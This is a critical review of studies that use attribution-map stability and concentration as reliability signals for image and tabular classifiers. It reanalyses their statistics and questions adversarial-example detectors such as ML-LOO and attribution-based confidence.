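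Robustness explains less of the variation in stability. Adding the smoothing block changed accuracy under PGD by at most 1.3 points on any dataset, yet it made the maps more stable under noise on all three. Some of the variation in stability is therefore separate from measured robustness, which is necessary for stability to be a useful additional measure. But on ImageNette, where smoothing improved stability most, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 70.8% to 66.6%, so the network with more stable maps was less accurate.

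## Do stability and concentration add anything when measured beside adversarial accuracy?

To answer this, a researcher has to measure stability, concentration, adversarial accuracy and reliability on the same networks. In *TriGuard*, Mahato and colleagues measured the first three on 15 image classifiers but did not measure reliability. Several of their measurements are also misleading.

### Fifteen image classifiers

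Mahato and colleagues trained five network designs on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network for only five passes through the training data, and some still classified poorly at the end.

For each network they ran a PGD attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.1, or 0.3 on CIFAR-10. They measured concentration by the entropy of the Integrated Gradients map. Their stability measure, the Attribution Drift Score, is the Euclidean distance between two Integrated Gradients maps of the same image, one with an all-zero reference and one with a blurred copy of the image as the reference. The main results are:

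| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | "Adv Error" (%) | Entropy | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SimpleCNN | 98.51 | 1.40 | 5.13 | 2.48 |
| | MobileNetV3 | 96.93 | 28.20 | 4.21 | 1.62 |
| | ResNet50 | 98.45 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 2.74 |
| | ResNet101 | 89.87 | 0.20 | 4.19 | 2.85 |
| | DenseNet121 | 99.18 | 0.00 | 4.37 | 3.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SimpleCNN | 90.63 | 0.40 | 6.06 | 3.43 |
| | MobileNetV3 | 84.00 | 7.60 | 5.16 | 10.95 |
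| | ResNet50 | 86.61 | 3.20 | 6.15 | 2.24 |
| | ResNet101 | 81.24 | 1.50 | 5.01 | 3.58 |
| | DenseNet121 | 92.45 | 0.00 | 6.08 | 6.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleCNN | 71.94 | 0.40 | 7.40 | 1.96 |
| | MobileNetV3 | 56.27 | 0.10 | 7.37 | 2.30 |
| | ResNet50 | 57.40 | 0.00 | 7.36 | 0.99 |
| | ResNet101 | 58.66 | 0.40 | 7.35 | 0.42 |
| | DenseNet121 | 76.21 | 0.00 | 7.27 | 4.13 |

Across the 15 networks, the correlation was −0.22 between entropy and drift, −0.45 between entropy and adversarial error, and 0.00 between drift and adversarial error. Mahato and colleagues conclude that the attribution measures complement adversarial performance and help expose hidden failures.

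Networks of similar accuracy can differ in drift, as *TriGuard* claims. On CIFAR-10, three of the networks were within 2.4 points in accuracy, while their drift ranged from 0.42 to 2.30. But a lack of correlation with adversarial error does not make drift useful, and *TriGuard* does not measure a reliability outcome, such as accuracy on shifted data, that drift could be tested against.

The paper's closest measure is accuracy on unaltered test images, which does not support using drift as a warning sign. DenseNet121 was the most accurate network on all three datasets, but it also had the highest drift on two of them and the second highest on the third.

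### A drift score that leaves the image alone

Unlike most stability scores, the drift score keeps the input fixed and changes the reference, so it does not measure stability under attack or under noise. (Mahato and colleagues do show maps of a digit before and after an attack, but only as pictures.)

A linear model makes the difference clear. With weights w and an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. With the blurred copy b as the reference, the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The drift is therefore

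$$\|a^{(1)} - a^{(2)}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i b_i)^2}$$

So a linear model has some drift even though its gradient map never changes. For a uniform grey image with 3,072 values of 0.5 and weights of ±0.01, blurring has no effect and the drift is 0.28.

Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the drift to 2.8, but the model still makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. In any network whose maps explain logits, multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the drift by that constant. A network with larger logits therefore gets a higher drift score even if it is no worse, which may be why DenseNet121 scored so high.

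By completeness, the first map sums to f(x) − f(0) and the second to f(x) − f(b), so the differences between them sum to f(b) − f(0). Drift therefore depends partly on how differently the network scores a blurred picture and a black one, and there is no obvious reason why a reliable network should score them alike.

Mahato and colleagues tested whether the choice of references matters by trying four pairs on one network, SimpleCNN on MNIST. The drift stayed between 15.97 and 17.21. Comparing networks requires their ranking to stay the same when the references change, which a test on one network cannot show.

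### What 15 networks can show

A correlation of 0.00 across 15 networks has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.51 to 0.51, so it does not show that drift and adversarial error are unrelated. The interval for the correlation of −0.45 is −0.78 to 0.08. Both intervals are calculated as if the 15 networks were independent, but they are five designs repeated on three datasets.

Recomputing the correlations within each dataset gives a very different picture:

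| Pair of measures | All 15 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and drift | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.64 |
| Entropy and "Adv Error" | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.50 | +0.54 |
| Drift and "Adv Error" | 0.00 | −0.86 | +0.65 | −0.50 |

The 0.00 comes from strong correlations with opposite signs that happen to cancel. It also depends heavily on one network, MobileNetV3 on MNIST. The correlation across the other 14 is +0.58.

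The correlations within datasets are no more trustworthy, since each is computed from five networks. The interval for the correlation of +0.54 on CIFAR-10 runs from −0.65 to 0.96, and even the interval for −0.86 includes zero. There are too few data to show whether drift is related to adversarial error, let alone whether it adds anything beyond it.

Pooling the datasets is also a problem because raw entropy depends on image size. All five CIFAR-10 networks have higher entropy than any of the others, so the −0.45 partly reflects differences between the datasets.

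The correlation between entropy and drift is −0.22. Focused maps have low entropy, so networks with more focused maps tended to have more drift. Mahato and colleagues also misread this correlation, taking it to suggest that more focused maps may be slightly more stable.

The ranking of the networks by concentration may also depend on the attribution method. *TriGuard* lists a second score for each network, based on SmoothGrad-Squared. These scores look like entropies, although the table doesn't label them that way. If they are entropies, SimpleCNN on MNIST has the least concentrated maps of the five networks under Integrated Gradients but the most concentrated under SmoothGrad-Squared.

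### Error or accuracy?

The "Adv Error" column cannot be the error rate on the whole test set. ResNet50 misclassified 42.6% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and an attack should not reduce that rate to 0.00%.

The adversarial error column probably reports adversarial accuracy instead. Mahato and colleagues list "accuracy under PGD attack" among the measures they recorded, and they do not define adversarial error. The values, which range from 0.00% to 0.40%, are also about what one would expect for accuracy at the bound used in *TriGuard*. Chen and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8/255, roughly a tenth of that bound, and accuracy fell to 0.00%.

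This is an inference from the numbers, and the column might instead give the share of correctly classified images whose predicted class the attack changed. In that case, an ordinarily trained ResNet50 withstood changes of 0.3 on every image it had classified correctly, which would almost certainly mean that the attack was not working. The study would then have no usable measure of robustness to compare with the maps.

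If the column is accuracy, the main examples in *TriGuard* show the opposite of what the paper says. *TriGuard* presents ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 as a network with no adversarial error whose drift of 0.99 suggests hidden instability. If the column is accuracy, the attack fooled this network every time. Its drift was the second lowest of all 15 networks, so drift would have reassured an evaluator about a network that had no resistance to attack.

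Their other example is DenseNet121 on MNIST, which they call silently brittle because it combines high accuracy with a drift of 3.53. If its accuracy under PGD attack was 0.00%, the drift score was not needed to reveal the weakness.

The −0.45 would also change meaning, implying that networks with more concentrated maps tend to be more robust, which is consistent with the effect of adversarial training on gradient maps. Entropy would then overlap with adversarial accuracy instead of complementing it. The 0.00 for drift would stay the same, because reversing a measure changes only the sign of a correlation.

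The robustness checks in *TriGuard* do not settle the question. Its "formal verification" includes a PGD search that counts a network as robust if it finds no successful attack, which does not prove that none exists. MobileNetV3 on MNIST passed even though PGD changed its prediction on many images under either reading of the column, so the check must have covered only some images or used a smaller bound.

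The study also used CROWN-IBP, a method that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. Only SimpleCNN on MNIST passed verification. Some of the other failures may be due to the software, since Mahato and colleagues report that dropout layers and complex connections prevented the software from computing useful limits for DenseNet121. They state that verified models can still have unstable explanations, but they describe the drift of SimpleCNN, the only network actually certified, as notably low.

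### Training for lower drift

Mahato and colleagues trained the 15 networks with an added penalty on the entropy of the loss gradient. They report that this lowers drift without reducing accuracy. For SimpleCNN on MNIST, they varied the strength λ of the penalty:

| | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 16.64 | 5.83 | 2.48 | 1.73 |
| Entropy | 4.47 | 5.09 | 5.13 | 5.29 |
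| Accuracy (%) | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 |

The fall in drift may be much smaller than it appears, because another table gives the same network a drift of 2.93 without the penalty, not 16.64. If 2.93 is right, the penalty at λ = 0.05 lowered drift only to 2.48. If both figures are right and come from separate training runs, repeating the training can change drift by 13.71, which is more than the difference between any two networks in the main results.

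*TriGuard* gives results with and without the penalty for 12 combinations of network and dataset. With the penalty, drift fell in six and rose in six, which is no better than chance. Accuracy also changed a lot for some networks, falling from 97.2% to 89.9% for ResNet101 on MNIST and rising from 43.9% to 57.4% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Differences this large suggest that training for five passes through the data left the results heavily dependent on chance.

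The penalty also failed to work as designed. It adds entropy to the loss, so training should favour concentrated gradients, but in the table above the entropy of the maps rises with λ. Across the 12 pairs, it rose in six and fell in six. Mahato and colleagues say in one place that the penalty encourages sparse maps and in another that it consistently produces more dispersed ones.

Their tests of faithfulness have a similar problem. They report that SmoothGrad-Squared consistently beat Integrated Gradients in both the deletion and insertion tests, but in their tables it won only one of the two in each of the four comparisons.

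### When the attack is too weak

A second study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), measured explanations and robustness together on tabular data. It compared two kinds of classifier, random forests and XGBoost, on four datasets, where the task was to detect phishing pages or malicious network traffic. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.

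The robustness index they used comes from *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), their earlier study of neural networks. It is the average accuracy under attack as the bound ε grows from zero to a maximum, here 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. They then introduced a counterpart for explanations, the Explainability Stability Index (ESI):

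$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

D̄(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP scores when the attacker can change each feature by up to ε. A higher ESI is supposed to mean a more stable explanation.

The two main attacks, ZOO and Square Attack, need no access to the model's internals. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly at a time and observing the effect on the loss. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

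| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
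| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO on the phishing data, scoring 0.98, but its ESI there is only 0.11. Its ESI ranges from 0.06 to 0.16 across the four datasets. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that robustness and explanation stability are distinct and that evaluators should measure both.

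But the robustness index of 0.98 comes from a failed attack, as the paper explains. A decision tree's output is constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds. ZOO estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input, which rarely cross a threshold, so the estimate is close to zero and the attack moves almost at random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness stayed the same when ZOO took 200 steps instead of 20. Square Attack, which does not estimate a gradient, lowered the index from 0.98 to 0.36.

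Using Square Attack, the stronger of the two attacks, removes most of the apparent conflict between robustness and ESI. Under ZOO, XGBoost is more robust than the random forest on all four datasets but has a lower ESI, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Under Square Attack, the random forest is more robust on three of the four datasets, and the measures agree on those three.

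The correlations across the eight models change in the same way. ESI's correlation with robustness is −0.28 under ZOO and +0.72 under Square Attack. Part of what ESI seemed to add was information about robustness that ZOO had missed.

This result is fragile, however. Without the random forest on the phishing data, the correlation falls from +0.72 to +0.29. The ESI values above also come from inputs that ZOO had altered. When Rajhans and Khawarev recomputed them with Square Attack, the correlation with robustness under that attack was about +0.26, and removing the same random forest changes it to −0.73. Eight models are too few to show whether ESI adds information beyond robustness, but they do show how much a weak attack can distort the comparison.

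ZOO's changes to the input usually left XGBoost's prediction unchanged but still altered the SHAP scores considerably, a finding that holds whether or not ZOO is a good attack. An analyst who uses those scores to decide which alerts to investigate could be misled even when the classifier is right. In principle, an evaluator who had run only ZOO could also have taken the unstable scores as a hint that something was wrong with the robustness result.

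Running a better attack would have been simpler and taken less compute. On the phishing data, ZOO needed 980 model queries per input at each bound, and Square Attack used 150.

A weak attack gave misleading results for neural networks as well as tree models. In their earlier study, Rajhans and Khawarev found that PGD did less damage than a single large step along the gradient, although PGD should be the stronger attack. They attribute this to PGD repeatedly pulling features back inside the bound. A simpler explanation is that PGD's ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.10, while the bound allowed up to 0.30. On UNSW-NB15, raising PGD's step size to 0.10 lowered the robustness index from 0.761 to 0.674, below the 0.713 for the single step.

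### What the stability index leaves out

ESI divides the drift at each bound by the drift at the largest bound, so it measures how early the explanation changes, not how much. If drift grows in proportion to ε, ESI is 0.5 regardless of the size of the final change. If drift jumps to its maximum at the smallest bound tested and stays there, the ten values of ε in this study give an ESI of about 0.056, assuming the integral uses the trapezoid rule. XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021 equals this minimum.

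The Square Attack results on that dataset show that the index can be misleading. XGBoost's SHAP scores changed by about ten times as much as the random forest's. XGBoost still had the higher ESI, 0.176 against 0.093 for the random forest, because its drift grew more gradually. The factor of ten is also hard to interpret, since the scores are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest.

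Rajhans and Khawarev recognise these limits and advise using ESI mainly to study a single model at different bounds, but they also suggest it as a criterion for choosing between models. When they used Square Attack, the random forest's advantage in ESI held on only two of the four datasets. When they repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, the random forest was ahead every time on only one dataset. But the gap between ZOO and Square Attack was large and consistent on all four.

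### Networks with equal adversarial accuracy

Another approach is to train networks that are equally robust but differ in stability, and then look for other differences between them. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) comes close to this. It compares standard adversarial training with a version that also penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients map:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Top-k overlap (%) |
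|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.7 | 73.0 | 46.1 |
| | With stability penalty | 85.5 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | 97.6 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| | With stability penalty | 97.6 | 82.3 | 77.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels before and after a change to the image rose by 35 points, while adversarial accuracy fell by only 1.4. This is much better evidence than *TriGuard*'s that stability is distinct from robustness. But accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so the extra stability neither indicated nor caused fewer errors on them.

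A network can also have fairly stable attribution maps but little adversarial robustness. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh et al.) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a top-1,000 overlap of 74.8% and an accuracy of 91.3%, but an adversarial accuracy of only 15.2%.

Chen and colleagues tried to change stability in both directions. They added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map when the image received random noise. They then searched for small changes to the image that would bring its map close to a chosen target, and counted a network as more stable if a larger distance remained. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network gave these results:

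| Training | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Distance before attack | Distance after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 64.9 | 35.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| Changes in map penalised | 64.9 | 35.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Changes in map rewarded | 64.6 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |

The distances are squared and in units of 10⁻⁷. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations can become much more or less robust while classification robustness stays the same. Surprisingly, the network scored as least stable on their measure when training had penalised changes in its map.

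The likely reason is that a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions, which also shrinks the distances between its maps. The attack removed 59%, 64% and 60% of the original distance in the three networks, so in relative terms they were about equally easy to manipulate. The sixfold difference in the final distance mostly reflects the difference before the attack.

With a larger network, ResNet18, rewarding changes in the map raised the final distance from 21.9 to 36.3. Adversarial accuracy stayed at about 29%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67.2% to 39.2%. A second measure should detect a loss like this when adversarial accuracy does not. The stability score improved instead, so an evaluator who relied on it would have preferred the much worse network.

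All these comparisons use ordinary test images, and accuracy on shifted data could behave differently. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) tests image classifiers with PGD and on CIFAR-10-C, a shifted version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise, weather effects and other damage. The proposed network gained about one point of accuracy under PGD, which the paper attributes to smoother and more focused sensitivity to the input. However, the paper compares saliency maps only by eye, so it has no attribution score to compare with the other results.

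*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image classifiers on adversarial robustness, accuracy on damaged images, accuracy on images from other domains and two measures related to shortcuts. It leaves out explainability because the results depend on the explanation method, which may behave differently from one network to another. A researcher could add a stability score to such a comparison by choosing one attribution method in advance and using it on networks of similar design. About 45 networks would narrow the confidence interval around a partial correlation of zero to ±0.3.

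## Can attributions tell which single predictions will be wrong?

Testing whether an attribution measure identifies a network's wrong predictions is much easier than comparing whole models, because one network makes thousands of test predictions, while comparing models requires dozens of trained networks. Adversarial accuracy is a single number for the whole network, so it can't distinguish one prediction from another. Here the attribution measure is instead compared with two measures that vary by input, the model's confidence and the size of the smallest input change that would alter the prediction.

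Studies that test one network at a time therefore hold adversarial accuracy fixed. But none of the attribution studies below controls for how hard each input is to attack, so a measure that seems to detect errors may only be detecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

### The model's own confidence

A classifier's softmax confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted class. It requires no extra computation. A monitor can reject every prediction whose confidence falls below some threshold and pass those cases to a person.

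Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, evaluate confidence scores by discarding the predictions below a confidence threshold, measuring the error rate among the rest, and averaging that rate over all thresholds. Suppose a model gets one of four predictions wrong, so its accuracy is 75% whatever its confidence scores are. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the error rate is 0 when one, two or three predictions are kept and 1/4 when all four are kept, for an average of 0.06. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, for an average of 0.52.

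They used this measure to compare softmax confidence with more elaborate scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Some test images came from the same source as the training data. Others were blurred or similarly damaged, showed unfamiliar varieties of a known class, or belonged to classes the network had never seen. No published method beat softmax confidence across all these conditions. Softmax confidence, or a version averaged over 50 runs with randomly disabled units, was best or close to best on all except the new classes.

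One alternative, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far a model's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images. With vision transformers and CIFAR-100 photographs, it did slightly better than softmax on images from new classes (average error rate 0.219 against 0.238) but much worse on unfamiliar varieties of known classes (0.158 against 0.070).

Rounding can make softmax confidence look weaker than it is in a comparison. When a network's confidence is very high, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its probabilities to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence had an AUC (the chance that a right prediction scores above a wrong one) of 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A new score with an AUC of 0.90 would beat softmax confidence only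 if the confidence was computed with 32-bit numbers.

The benchmark did not include any attribution-based scores, so one could still do better. But it shows that beating a weak baseline, or beating softmax on one kind of unfamiliar image, is not enough to establish that a score can identify wrong predictions.

### Confidence from masking important features

Probably the closest existing use of concentration as a reliability signal is attribution-based confidence, which Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*. They observed that wrong predictions on attacked or unfamiliar inputs often depend on a small set of features with high attribution. If so, changing those features should often change the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

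1. Compute an attribution A_j for each feature x_j, using Integrated Gradients or a version of SHAP.
2. Divide the size of each attribution by the size of the feature's value, and scale the results to sum to 1:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

3. Make many copies of the input. In each copy, set feature j to its reference value (black, for a pixel) with probability P_j.
4. Run the model on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original predicted class.

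Two linear models show how concentration affects the result. Each has four features, all equal to 1, and predicts "yes" if the weighted sum exceeds 6. The first has weights of 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has four weights of 2.5, so both sums are 10. The first model's prediction changes whenever the procedure masks the first feature. This happens in 97% of copies, so the confidence is 0.03. The second model's prediction changes only if the procedure masks at least two features, and the confidence is 0.74.

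Neither confidence nor robustness would separate these two cases. The scores are equal, so softmax probabilities computed from them would be equal too. An attacker who can move each feature by ε lowers both scores by 10ε, so the predictions are equally hard to attack. In principle, concentration can therefore provide information that confidence and robustness do not.

That information may not indicate whether a prediction is wrong. A correct diagnosis may depend on one small tumour, and masking the tumour should change the diagnosis. The method would therefore give that diagnosis low confidence, for the same reason it gives low confidence to a prediction based on a hospital's mark.

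With a black reference, the ratio A_j/x_j in step 2 is the average slope of the output along the path from black to the real image. Jha and colleagues prove that this approximates the model's sensitivity to the feature, but the proof assumes that the model is nearly linear. Even in a linear model, masking a feature changes the output by A_j, not by A_j/x_j. A dim pixel and a bright one with the same weight are equally likely to be masked, although masking the dim one changes the output much less. Masking a black pixel has no effect, so the score cannot measure the model's reliance on dark regions.

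The published procedure also leaves the amount of masking unclear, although this amount affects every confidence value. The probabilities sum to 1, so if the software masks each feature independently, it changes one feature per copy on average. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that would rarely alter any prediction, and nearly every input would get a confidence close to 1. The results vary much more than this, so the experiments presumably masked more. The illustrations in the paper mask between 0.2% and 4% of the top-scoring pixels.

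In the main test on unfamiliar inputs, a network trained on handwritten digits also received pictures of clothing and of letters in various typefaces. The confidence exceeded 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. A monitor that rejected every other picture would catch 81% of the clothing and 74% of the letters, but it would also reject 30% of the digits. If the network was about 99% accurate, as digit classifiers usually are, at least 29 of every 30 rejected digits would have been classified correctly.

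When Jha and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, average confidence fell along with accuracy. But a score can track average accuracy across rotations without identifying which digits the network gets wrong at a given rotation.

They compare the attribution score with only one other score, a calibrated version of the network's output, in a single plot for digits rotated by 50 degrees. They do not report how well either score separates right from wrong predictions, and they give no results for plain softmax confidence. The experiments therefore do not establish that attribution improved on confidence.

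An overconfident network can still give its wrong predictions lower confidence than its right ones, even if it reports 99.9% confidence for predictions that are right 90% of the time. A monitor that rejects the least confident predictions needs only this ranking. The overconfidence they cite to partly justify a new score therefore doesn't show that such a monitor needs one.

A better test would be easy to run. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues was 94.35% accurate, so it would make about 565 errors on 10,000 test images. A researcher could test whether attribution-based confidence helps identify those errors beyond what softmax confidence already shows. Masking the same number of random pixels as a control would show whether the attributions matter or whether any masking would work as well.

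*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) nevertheless proposes the method as a guard that checks a system's predictions while it runs. One advantage is that developers don't need to recalibrate the method when they retrain the model. The paper acknowledges that developers would have to justify the assumption that attributions accurately represent each feature's contribution. This is difficult because common attribution methods are not always faithful. The paper also expects that a system would need a separate guard to check its environment.

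### Detecting attacked inputs

The same group had used masking earlier to detect attacks. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) masked the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores and counted how often the predicted label changed:

| Dataset | Pixels masked | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
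|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Top 20% | 19% | 72% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| ImageNet | Top 0.4% | 33% | 71–76% | 71% | 97% | 95% |

FGSM takes a single large step along the gradient of the loss. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the network, so their images tend to end up just across the decision boundary. This may be why masking reversed almost all of them on ImageNet. Directly measuring each image's distance from the boundary might have detected them equally well.

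The masking test raises many false alarms when used as a detector. If a monitor flagged every ImageNet picture whose label changed after masking, it would flag a third of the ordinary ones. On digits, it would flag 19% of the ordinary pictures and miss 28% to 47% of the attacked ones.

The results were better for adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that make a network report an object such as a banana. A banana patch fooled the network on 347 of 1,000 photographs, and masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label in 99.7% of those cases. Most of the masked pixels were in the patch. Adversarial accuracy measured with small changes to every pixel does not cover large changes to a few, so attribution could plausibly reveal a weakness here that the standard attack test misses. But Jha and colleagues did not compare the result with softmax confidence or random masking.

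In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead used the spread of the scores in each map. They scored each pixel by how much the probability of the predicted class fell when that pixel was set to zero, then took the interquartile range of the scores (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Attacked images usually had a wider range than ordinary ones.

Interquartile range and concentration measure different properties of an attribution map. If one pixel scores 1 and thousands score zero, the map is as concentrated as possible, but its interquartile range is zero. Jha and colleagues associate attacks with high scores on a few pixels, while Yang and colleagues associate them with larger differences among the scores of many pixels.

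The range may also depend heavily on confidence. In a two-class model with predicted probability p, removing a pixel that contributes a small amount w to the logit changes the probability by about

$$p(1-p)\,w$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25w, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099w. The scores are about 25 times as spread out for the uncertain prediction, even if each pixel contributes the same amount to the logit in both cases. This fits the finding that the simple version failed on attacks that made the network confident in the wrong class.

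To deal with such attacks, Yang and colleagues also compute the scores for neurons in the network's middle layers. They then train a logistic regression on the ranges from all of these neurons to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. The method is called ML-LOO, short for "multi-layer leave one out".

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the detector caught 98% of Carlini–Wagner and PGD images at a 5% false alarm rate, with AUCs of 0.995 and 0.999. It outperformed three other detectors on both attacks. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, it caught 66% of Carlini–Wagner images and 75% of PGD images at the same false alarm rate, but only 7% and 21% when that rate was 1%.

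The false alarm rate matters because attacks are usually rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 500 ordinary inputs and at most 10 attacks.

The results also depended on which attacks the detector was trained on. After training on Carlini–Wagner images with a range of confidence levels, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.988 for high-confidence attacks, 0.840 for mixed ones and 0.711 for low-confidence ones. The low-confidence images seem to be the same ones on which it had earlier scored 0.995, since another detector has identical results in both tests. If so, the change in training alone would account for the drop.

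*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) describes a small neural network trained to recognise attacks from SHAP scores. The scores are for neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of pixels, because these neurons represent higher-level features. For CIFAR-10, 64 neurons and ten classes give 640 scores per picture. The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. It did about as well on kinds of attack left out of its training, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.973.

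It is unclear how much the SHAP scores contributed to this. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values h_j. If SHAP explains the logit of class i, and we treat the neurons as independent, the score of neuron j is

$$w_{ij}\,(h_j - \bar{h}_j)$$

where w_ij is a fixed weight and h̄_j is the neuron's average value. The 640 scores are then just the 64 neuron values, shifted and multiplied by constants. A detector trained on the neuron values themselves would have the same information, though it might learn less easily from them. Fidel and colleagues do not report that comparison.

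Neither detector was compared with plain softmax confidence. Yang and colleagues also left out ordinary images that the network had misclassified, so all the errors in their test came from attacks. A high detection rate in that test is no evidence that attributions reveal a network's mistakes on ordinary images.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

All of these detectors faced attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both. Fidel and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and Yang and colleagues do not report any. Jha and colleagues reasonably argue that fooling the classifier and the attribution check together is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but they do not measure how much harder. Experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues show that an attacker can also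 manipulate attribution maps.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason for doubting high detection rates. Suppose a detector handles every change up to size ε around an image x. This means that the system labels x correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the copy. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is always right within ε/2 of x:

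1. Given an altered image within ε/2 of x, run the system. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but a detector with a very high success rate still implies a classifier that is just as robust at half the distance, without any extra training data. Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, and there is little evidence that more computation at inference time would help.

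Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors. For 12, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The earlier masking detector by Jha and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, but only because its results were modest. They implied at least 30% accuracy on ImageNet when an attacker could change each pixel by 2/255. An adversarially trained classifier already reached 55% against changes half that size. A similar argument in reverse shows that this classifier implies a slow detector with 55% accuracy at 2/255.

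ML-LOO was not among the 14, but the same calculation applies to it. With a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 98% of PGD images with changes of up to 0.03, or about 8/255. Subtracting the false alarms, the 2% of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% leaves more than 79% if that error rate was below 14%. The result would then imply a classifier with more than 79% accuracy against changes of about 4/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79%.

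The paper's figures show that the detector's worst case is below 98%. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.03 can choose to change it by only 0.005, and the detector caught 23% of successful attacks of that size. An attacker could exploit this knowing only that the detector is better at catching larger changes.

Newer work still reports high detection rates against fixed attacks. *CausAdv* (2024) looks for unusual statistics in how much each convolutional filter matters to a prediction, and reports detecting 100% of images from one iterative attack on ImageNet. It combines several detection strategies, so one may catch an attack that another misses. This result does not show how well the system would detect attacks adapted to all of those strategies.

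### Unfamiliar images and text

A model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on unfamiliar inputs because its stated aim is to detect the classifier's failures, but it tests whether a score detects the change in the data. For example, a model may still correctly label a bear of an unfamiliar breed "bear", and rejecting that prediction would not prevent an error. The clothing test for attribution-based confidence avoids part of this problem, because any digit label for a shirt is wrong. But a shirt is easier to detect than a badly written digit.

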